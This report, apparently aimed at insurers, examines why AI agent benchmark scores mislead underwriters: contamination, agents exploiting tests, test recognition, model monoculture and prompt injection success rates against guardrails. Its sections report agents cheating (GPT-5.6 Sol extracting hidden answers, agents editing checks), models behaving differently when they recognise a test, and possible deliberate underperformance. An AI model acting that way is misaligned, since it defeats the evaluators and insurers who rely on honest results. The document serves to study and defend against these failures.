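An insurer that runs the same test on its policyholders' agents every year learns something only if the score keeps its meaning. An agent can do better on a test than with customers for four reasons:

- The developer trained the model on the test items.
- The developer trained it on material in the test's format.
- The agent finds the answers, or exploits the scoring, while it takes the test.
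- The agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

### How a small error in the score becomes a large one in the price

Suppose the travel company's agent makes a costly error in 0.5% of test conversations but in 1.5% of conversations with real customers. On the earlier figures (500,000 conversations a year, one claim per 20 costly errors and $2,000 per claim), the insurer expects 125 claims costing $250,000 but gets 375 costing $750,000. If it adds 40% to the expected cost of claims for expenses and profit, it collects $350,000 in premiums and loses $400,000 before paying its own expenses.

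The agent's accuracy was 98.5%, only one point below its test score of 99.5%. Researchers usually report score inflation in points of accuracy, which obscures how much it matters to an insurer. Ten points of inflation hide a sixth of the failures when they raise a score from 40% to 50%, but two-thirds when they raise it from 85% to 95%.

A longer test doesn't help either. Running 300,000 conversations instead of 3,000 narrows the margin of error, but around the wrong rate.

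### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. A model trained on a test question may recall the answer instead of working it out. This exposure, known as contamination, makes the error rate look lower than it is, so insurers set the premium too low.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect of contamination. It compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match it. In 15 minutes, human volunteers solved about 4.1 of the public problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on it. Models with bigger drops tended to assign a higher probability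 to the text of the public problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The correlation was modest, though, and some badly affected models showed little sign of memorisation.

The scores of the frontier models of 2024 barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues thought these models could probably solve simple arithmetic problems whether or not they had seen them before.

Frontier models have since shown signs of contamination on harder tests too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from public software projects, and developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability for a year and a half. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording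 of the task for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number.

The audit also examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly automated tests that reject correct fixes. That share can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 for being hard. Contamination can help a model pass flawed tests. One problem's hidden tests checked for a setting that its description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

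About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that has not memorised the fixes should therefore struggle to score far above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI found rarer and milder contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it recommended at the time.

The audit proved exposure but did not measure how many points it added. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this in a controlled experiment with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and nothing in it revealed the right one. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on each task. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The training repeated each answer many times, so an answer that appeared only once on a website would probably add less.

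Whoever holds the training data can search it for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The items included airline and retail customer service tasks from a later version of τ-bench, so a similar report from a model provider would help the travel company's underwriter.

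Outsiders without the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence on test items. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks and then tried ten detection methods. The leaked questions raised one model's average score by nearly nine points more than clean training did. Several methods identified those questions fairly well at first, but a short round of further training weakened the signs while preserving much of the gain. When the leaked questions were added in the final stage of training, to a model that could already reason at length, most methods did little better than chance.

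*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable in all settings. An underwriter should therefore give little weight to an applicant's statement that a detector found nothing.

### Practice on the same kind of question

A developer can remove every test item from the training data and still leave thousands of near-copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched data used to train Olmo 3, one of the few models whose training data is public, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one equivalent. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single filter of the kind developers use removed more than 6.5%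 of the equivalents.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those puzzles and on the half the model had never seen. It didn't rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, so the model seemed to have learned the style of the test rather than reasoning in general. The evidence for this is weak, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the detective puzzles, which may have been too hard for it. When the team diluted the rewritten puzzles to four in 10,000 training items, its estimate of how often such items occur naturally, scores on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks.

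An insurer can't expose this problem with new test items in the old format. Suppose the travel company's software supplier trains its agent on simulated customers who are polite, make one request and give their booking number when asked. The agent will then do well on any new test with similar customers. The underwriter would have to test the same skill in another form, for example with customers who change their minds or mix up two trips. If real customers resemble the simulated ones, the higher score reflects a real improvement in the agent. The premium is too low only to the extent that real customers differ from the simulated ones.

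### Answers found during the test

An agent that can read files, run code and search the web may find the answers while being tested. The developer Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that in all four agent benchmarks it used, agents could look up the reference solution on the web or in the software's change history. Poolside blocked access to the history, checked its runs afterwards and found no significant cheating. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks, found 219 flaws that agents could exploit.

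How evaluators treat cheating can decide the result. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs:

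| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but an insurer that wants independent evidence should know about the arrangement.

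Evaluators detect cheating by reading records of what the agent did. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, language models read every run and people checked each suspected exploit. They counted an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning is visible.

Counting cheating as success makes the premium too low, but counting it as failure may make it too high, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. An insurer still has good reason to count it as failure. A coding agent that edits a customer's checks so that the software passes them delivers faulty software, and the customer may sue. The rate of cheating is therefore itself useful to an underwriter, although METR notes that it can change with the wording of the instructions. METR also warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour,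 they may have learned to evade detection.

### Agents that recognise a test

Test conversations often look artificial, with tidy requests, invented names and a single correct outcome. A model's ability to tell them from real use is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. An earlier study by Needham and others (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

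Developers have seen the same thing in their own tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that make no such remark may still recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models alone.

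Recognising a test affects claims only if it changes behaviour, which the transcript experiment didn't measure. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on ordinary failures such as refund errors. It may be small there, because an agent that misreads fare rules will probably misread them in a test as well. The danger is greater for actions the agent can take or refrain from, such as exceeding its authority or concealing a mistake.

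An insurer will set the premium too low if an agent behaves better in tests than in use, and too high if the agent takes risks in a test because it has worked out that the money isn't real. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which would lead an insurer covering misuse to underestimate the harm the model could do.

### Misranked applicants

If tests understated every applicant's error rate by the same factor, an insurer could correct its prices once claims came in, but it is harder to correct for errors that differ between applicants. Suppose one applicant's agent has a true error rate of 1.5% but a tested rate of 0.5%, while another's true and tested rates are both 1%. Based on the tested rates, the insurer charges the first applicant half as much as the second, although the first applicant's losses will be 50% higher. The second applicant finds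 a better offer elsewhere, and the insurer keeps the customer it has undercharged.

The best available evidence suggests that contamination usually changes model rankings little. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded items from four benchmarks. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and none of these models moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs of unequal contamination. A model that researchers had deliberately trained on test items fell 17 places, which shows that the method can detect such contamination.

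This is good news for anyone using benchmarks to choose a model, but an underwriter has reasons to be careful with it. The models tested are several years old and range from weak to strong. Applicants are likely to use a few frontier models with similar scores, and a small difference in contamination could change how those models rank. The method also can't detect contamination that all the models share. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found suspicious gains of uneven size in many models and concluded that similar scores may deserve quite different levels of trust.

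Premiums can also be wrong when a test ranks agents correctly. Suppose two agents have true error rates of 4% and 2%, and score inflation lowers each measured rate by one percentage point, to 3% and 1%. If premiums are proportional to measured error rates, the safer agent's premium will be a third of the other's instead of half.

### Remedies and what they cost

An insurer can keep its test items off the web. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks with trained human graders, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. A private item still reaches the model's provider the first time someone uses it to test a hosted model. Zhang and colleagues believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but held back some problems in case they did. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faulty items like those in FrontierMath.

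Newly written test items can't be in an existing model's training data, but they are expensive. To build GSM1k, Scale AI started with 2,108 draft problems. Reviewers rejected about a third, mostly because a second person got a different answer, and Scale AI cut more to match the original set, which left 1,205. At that rate, the travel company's insurer would need about 5,250 drafts for a test of 3,000 conversations, and conversations take longer to write than arithmetic problems.

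A language model can reword a test at almost no cost, which defeats simple recall. But in Singh's experiment, earlier exposure to the test still added 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after more thorough changes to the task's structure. Rewording can also make questions harder. Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on reworded items from one benchmark, so an insurer that attributed the whole drop to contamination would wrongly accuse applicants whose models had not seen the test.

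Reviewing a sample of real conversations avoids all four problems, because there is no test to prepare for or recognise. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the travel company's conversations. They would expect to find five costly errors if the error rate is 0.5%, as it was in testing, and 15 if it is 1.5%. If the insurer reconsiders the price whenever they find ten or more, it will catch the higher rate about 93% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. The review would take 83 hours at five minutes per conversation.

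The drawbacks are that reviewers see customers' personal data, and that a sample of 1,000 gives almost no information about errors that occur once in 100,000 conversations. The insurer also has to set the first premium before the agent has any customers. It could instead replay old conversations, with the new agent writing the replies. Li and colleagues tested a version of this and found that replayed conversations kept traces of the model that wrote the original. Replacing more of the messages didn't remove these traces, so a replay only approximates real use.

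Mixides reports that Gallagher Re considers the methods of Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis harder to game. Epoch AI publishes results from its own tests and from outside sources. Running its own tests prevents developers from choosing favourable conditions, while outside results cover more tests than Epoch could run itself. An insurer could similarly compare an agent's scores on private and public tests of the same skill. A large gap would be a warning sign, but an average of the two would still include any inflation in the public scores.

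### When premiums depend on the test

Few people have a reason to cheat on an insurer's test today, because few premiums depend on one. That will change if a better score saves a business tens of thousands of dollars a year. When a town buys a fire engine to raise its fire-protection score, it also becomes better able to fight fires, but a software supplier that tunes its agent to an insurer's test may raise the score without making the agent safer.

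Information about a hidden test can leak even if the model never sees the questions, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same test as one way this happens. Suppose a supplier prepares 20 versions of an agent, all with a true error rate of 1%, and has each one tested on the same 3,000 conversations. The average version will make 30 errors, but the best of the 20 will typically make about 20 by luck alone. If the supplier submits that version's result, a premium proportional to the error rate will be about a third too low, even though nobody cheated and that version is no better than the others.

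Feedback makes contamination worse. A business that learns which questions its agent got wrong can fix the underlying fault or add an instruction that covers only those questions. Rerunning the same questions won't show which it did.

An insurer could limit how often an applicant may take the test, count every attempt, and report the types of failure without revealing the questions. It could also keep a second set of questions that it uses only once, after the applicant has fixed the reported failures, and base the premium on that result. Each set becomes less reliable with use, so the insurer would have to pay for new questions at every renewal. Retesting after every model update, as Gallagher Re recommends, would use up questions even faster. Insurers could split the cost of a common pool of questions, but a supplier that learned to game those questions would get a lower premium from all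 of them.

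## What follows when everyone relies on the same few tests

A test that every insurer uses can be gamed. Gallagher Re also believes that models can become more alike when developers all aim for high scores on the same tests. Pocock, quoted by Rosanes, says this "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems and increasing concentration risk."

Relying on the same few tests could hide the differences between models, and it could also make the models more alike. If the differences are only hidden, an insurer can find them with better tests and spread its policies across several models, but spreading policies gives less protection if the models are becoming more alike. The second effect would also reduce the first, because models that are more alike have fewer differences to hide.

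### Do shared tests hide differences?

The first claim rests on three premises:

1. Buyers and insurers compare models by their scores on well-known benchmarks.
2. Those scores mostly reflect one general ability.
3. Models with similar general ability differ in ways that affect claims.

If all three are true, the scores hide differences that an insurer would want to price.

The premise that everyone relies on the same few tests is reasonable, although developers now publish more than a handful of scores. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Google launched Gemini 3 with results on 19 benchmarks. But additional results add little information if the tests measure much the same thing.

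Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into one scale. This method finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Most of the remaining components looked like noise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation.

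In another analysis, Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Tests from different fields, such as maths and coding, correlated almost as strongly as tests from the same field. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that median correlation would rank a pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI cautions that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Most applicants use recent models, so opposite rankings are probably more common among the models an underwriter sees.

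Scores also distinguish poorly between the top models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from six benchmarks. For each of three underlying abilities, it calculated the range of ranks each of the five top-scoring models could plausibly hold. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

The same analysis supports the third premise. One of its three abilities was resistance to common misconceptions, which an insurer covering false answers would want to see separately because a general score would partly hide it. The second component in Epoch AI's data also supports the premise, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the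 component "Claudiness". An average across all benchmarks would obscure this strength in operating software, which would matter to an underwriter insuring an agent that operates a booking system.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may make a model better at everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation. If there is one deep ability, a model with rising scores should also get better at tasks the benchmarks leave out, such as following a refund policy, but if the abilities are separate, it may not improve at those tasks at all until somebody tests for them.

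An underwriter can use benchmark scores to tell strong models from weak ones fairly reliably, and a few benchmarks will do that nearly as well as 20. Money for another test is better spent on measuring something the general factor behind those scores doesn't capture, such as how often the model gives false answers.

### Do shared tests make models alike?

The second claim needs different premises:

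1. Developers train their models to do well on the same few benchmarks.
2. Training for the same benchmarks makes models behave more alike.
3. Models that behave alike also make the same mistakes.

If these are true, a reliance on few tests makes it likelier that one cause will produce claims from policyholders who use different models.

The first premise has some support. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a survey of tens of thousands of papers, which found that machine-learning research was concentrating on fewer benchmark datasets each year and that more than half of all dataset use traced back to 12 institutions. The survey covers only published research, though, and developers of frontier models don't publish everything they train for.

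It is easier to study whether models behave alike than why they do. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

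These numbers look more dramatic than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study's only baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request will score much higher even if they express different ideas. For example, one model might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both answers are short metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from the original study and found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

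Neither team had human answers as a baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the measurement problem by asking for single words. It gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models answered "oak" to that request 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency doesn't explain this concentration. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

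This is good evidence that models share habits. But "oak" is a correct answer, so agents that agree on it pose no risk to an insurer. The evidence that models share mistakes is less settled. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models can disappear, depending on the baseline and which models are compared.

### Rival explanations for the similarity

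Shared training data is one obvious cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many frontier models may draw on overlapping web text, such as text from Common Crawl. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide experimental support for the idea that models pick up their favourite answers from early training on such text. They took a small Llama model that had only learned to predict text and trained it to follow instructions. The instruction training material included 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the experiment. The model still developed a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics.

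The team then added one new metaphor per topic. When the new metaphor matched the one the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When the new metaphor was about food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model still favoured a river. It began to use the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. Later training therefore mostly strengthened preferences the model already had, at least in this one small model and one kind of writing.

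Similar training methods may also explain why models give the same answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier researchers most consistently attribute this to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Parikh examined three open training pipelines and found that the first step of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, moved models furthest towards the common answers. These findings are compatible with the Llama experiment. Early training may make one answer more likely than the others, and post-training may make the model choose it almost every time.

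Models may also resemble one another because their training data includes text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues suggest this contamination as a possible cause, though they consider the causes unclear. It would explain why rival companies' models share whole phrases. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites several studies in which training on model-written text reduced variety. But developers rarely disclose how much of their data other models wrote, so outsiders can't tell how much of the similarity comes from this contamination.

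No published study appears to isolate the effect of shared tests. These tests would influence a model largely through post-training, so their effect is hard to separate from that of similar training methods. If chasing the same scores were steadily making models more alike, newer models should be more conformist. Parikh found that they were in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but found the reverse in the latest Claude generation. He found no overall trend after accounting for differences between large and small versions.

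The nearest comparison comes from Kaggle, where people compete on the same problem and see their scores on a shared leaderboard. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 Kaggle contests. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names, but Burtch found no significant change in the approaches people took. Competitors judged by the same score evidently don't all adopt the same strategy. However, the leaderboards existed before and after ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of AI tools rather than of shared tests. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed.

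Researchers could directly test whether shared tests make models fail alike by starting with 20 copies of one base model. They would train ten for the same benchmark and each of the other ten for a different one, then give all 20 the same unrelated tasks. If shared tests do have this effect, the first ten should have more mistakes in common than the other ten.

Until someone runs it, the second claim is plausible but unproven. Shared mistakes produce the same insurance claims whether they come from tests or from data, so an insurer can worry about them without knowing the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the similarity comes mainly from web text, Gallagher Re's better tests would help insurers see it but wouldn't make the models more varied.

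### One certificate for every insurer

The tests insurers use can create shared weaknesses even if the models are quite different. If every insurer accepts the same certificate, such as AIUC-1, any risk it omits goes unchecked in every portfolio.

In this invented example, ten insurers each cover 100 retailers, and each insurer's separate test has a 20% chance of missing a given fault. The table compares separate tests with a shared certificate. In the last two rows, the insurers have pooled their budgets to buy a certificate that misses 5% of faults. In the final row, each insurer also runs a small check of its own that catches half of what the certificate misses.

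| Arrangement | Insurers that miss the fault, on average | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate tests | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| One certificate of the same quality | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| One better certificate | 0.5 | 1 in 20 |
| Better certificate and separate checks | 0.25 | 1 in 20,000 |

A single certificate of the same quality doesn't change the average, but the insurers now all miss the same faults, which is a serious problem for a reinsurer with a share in all ten portfolios. The better certificate lowers the average, though one fault in 20 would still get into every portfolio. The calculation assumes that separate tests fail independently. Testers who read the same research and buy the same tools would often miss the same things, so in practice separate tests would protect less than the first and last rows suggest.

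Having no common standard also has drawbacks. A software supplier whose customers use ten insurers might have to go through ten tests. A reinsurer offered two portfolios, with tested error rates of 0.5% and 1%, couldn't tell whether the second was riskier or its test was harder.

Trout and colleagues favour common standards and cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. UL writes safety standards, tests products against them and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. A manufacturer can have a product tested once instead of satisfying each insurer separately. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage the use of certain AI standards in underwriting, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover.

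Credit ratings before 2008 show how the same arrangement can go wrong. Investors, banks and regulators relied heavily on the grades that a few agencies gave to bonds. The agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, and badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. Because so many institutions trusted the same grades, this mistake affected portfolios around the world.

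Insurers contributed to the damage. They couldn't properly assess the mortgage products they covered, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article quotes an OECD report, which found that insurers' guarantees raised the credit standing of complex products and made them more attractive to investors.

UL's founders had a reason to want strict tests, because insurers paid for the fires that bad products caused, whereas the rating agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded. Mistakes in UL's field also come to light early. A badly designed lamp causes fires one house at a time, so insurers can spot the pattern and engineers can revise the standard. The agencies' mistake stayed largely hidden until house prices fell nationwide, when it was too late to correct.

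Ordinary errors, such as wrong refunds, would produce a steady trickle of complaints that the designers of an AI certificate could use to improve it. A dormant fault shared by thousands of agents might produce no complaints for years and then cause all its losses in a week. Insurers can therefore rely on a common certificate more safely for ordinary errors than for shared faults, and should focus their own checks on shared faults.

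CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Having several verifiers could bring a variety of methods, but it might also let developers shop around for the most favourable one, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. Insurers could prevent this by choosing the verifier themselves or assigning one at random.

### Size and brand as substitutes for evidence

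Mixides also reports Pocock's warning that, without better evaluations, a market could fall back on "scale and brand as proxies for safety". The warning is believable because insurers that price AI cover from revenue and headcount can just as easily find out who developed a model.

A developer's size is some evidence of how risky its models are. A large company can afford more testing, hears about failures from millions of users and has a reputation to protect. But an insurer can't use the developer's name to distinguish between its models, which may differ a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a far lower hallucination rate than its GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The insurer also can't tell from the name what the retailer has allowed its agent to do.

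Even if the famous developer's model is safer, favouring it can leave the insurer worse off. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 1,000 retailers, each with expected losses of $10,000 a year, half use a famous developer's model and half use a rival's. The insurer offers a discount for the famous model, and 200 retailers switch to it. If that model causes 10% fewer ordinary claims, the insurer saves $200,000 a year on those 200 retailers. But a fault in the model that costs $500,000 per retailer would now cost the insurer $350 million instead of $250 million. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments already depend on three providers, so most portfolios already have little variety.

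Spreading policies across several famous developers would help, though perhaps less than insurers hope. In Parikh's data, the most common answer made up an average of 64% of responses among models from the established labs, compared with 56% among small, specialised and community-tuned models. But choosing obscure models for variety would be a poor remedy, because some of their variety consists of mistakes. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model gave the most unusual answers, and of 22 sampled answers that no other model gave, seven were invalid, including "barometer" as a type of weather.

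An insurer that can't afford a thorough test can still run a small one, which is better than trusting the brand. If 300 conversations produced no costly error, the highest plausible error rate would be 1% by the rule of three. At ten cents each, the conversations would cost $30, not including the cost of grading the answers.

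## Testing guardrails that face unlimited inputs

A few hundred realistic simulated conversations can give a rough upper bound on an agent's ordinary errors, because future customers will behave much like the simulated ones, but they can't bound losses from attacks, because attackers look for whatever the test left out. Guardrails are an agent's main protection against attackers, so an underwriter needs to know how well they work and how long test results stay valid.

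### The main kinds of guardrail

An input filter checks text that reaches the model, such as a customer's message or a web page the agent has opened. An output filter checks the model's reply or its next action. Many filters are models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, so they sometimes make errors. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes using both types. Probes check incoming data for malicious instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before they take effect.

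With permission limits, the software around the model blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. If an action requires human approval, the software holds it until an employee allows it.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) combines the last two by sorting an agent's actions into seven classes. The agent may read data, add records and pay small sums on its own. If it tries to overwrite a record, the software only produces a preview of the change, and if it tries to delete a database, the software only logs the proposal. Large payments wait for a person's approval, and anything that commits the business to an outsider goes to a designated employee. The software assigns the class based on the amount of money involved and whether the action can be undone, regardless of how the model describes it.

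### What a static test measures

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks and reports the percentage that the guardrail blocked. Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat, and a sudden drop in the score shows that an update has broken something. But the score depends on which attacks are on the list. A guardrail that blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks scores 99%. If the tester adds 1,000 easy attacks and the guardrail blocks them all, the score rises to 99.5%, although the guardrail hasn't changed.

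Gallagher Re objects that the possible inputs are practically infinite, Risk & Insurance reports. That alone wouldn't make testing useless, because an insurer can sample ordinary conversations at random, as pollsters do when they estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand. But such a sample wouldn't represent attackers' messages, because attackers search for inputs that work and then reuse them.

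A score of 99% is compatible with very different numbers of successful attacks. Suppose the retailer's agent faces 10,000 attacks a year. If attackers picked at random from the tester's list, about 100 would succeed. If they found one of the ten attacks that work and shared it, nearly every attack could succeed until somebody fixed the fault.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It has stopped reporting one public benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now also runs adaptive tests, in which a human or automated attacker changes its approach after seeing how the model responds. These tests measure how much effort a successful attack takes, so a result means little without the number of attempts.

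### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A guardrail that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. If its failure rate is cut to a tenth, attackers can offset the improvement by trying ten times as often, which takes little extra effort if a program writes the messages.

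This formula suits losses that can happen only once, such as the theft of a whole customer database. For losses that can recur, such as fraudulent refunds, the insurer needs the expected number of failures, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to all queries and finds that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, the broadest of which includes gibberish. An insurer would want a narrower definition, since gibberish rarely leads to a claim.

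### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

Developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts, so readers can check the formula. The figures here all concern prompt injection. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for the other models come from Anthropic's system card, which uses a newer benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers.

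| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

An attacker's chance of success rises steeply with the number of attempts, but by less than the formula predicts, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer's graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, and all of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attackers would have succeeded in about nine of them. An underwriter who applied the 0.54% average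 to a policyholder would far underestimate the risk if the policyholder's agent resembled the vulnerable scenario, and far overestimate it if the agent resembled one of the other 13.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later attempts. On the other hand, many attempts that repeat the same idea may count as only one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. An underwriter should ask a red team how many distinct weaknesses it found as well as how many attacks succeeded.

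A safeguard can improve one measure of security without improving another. When Anthropic added its probes to Opus 4.8 in the graphical interface tests, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. That rise may be due to chance, but the probes evidently protected less against a persistent attacker than against one who tries once.

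The results may not be directly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other developers' public versions may have had some. The benchmark is also a fixed list of 1,130 existing attacks that worked on several models, so someone who wrote new attacks for Opus 5 might succeed more often.
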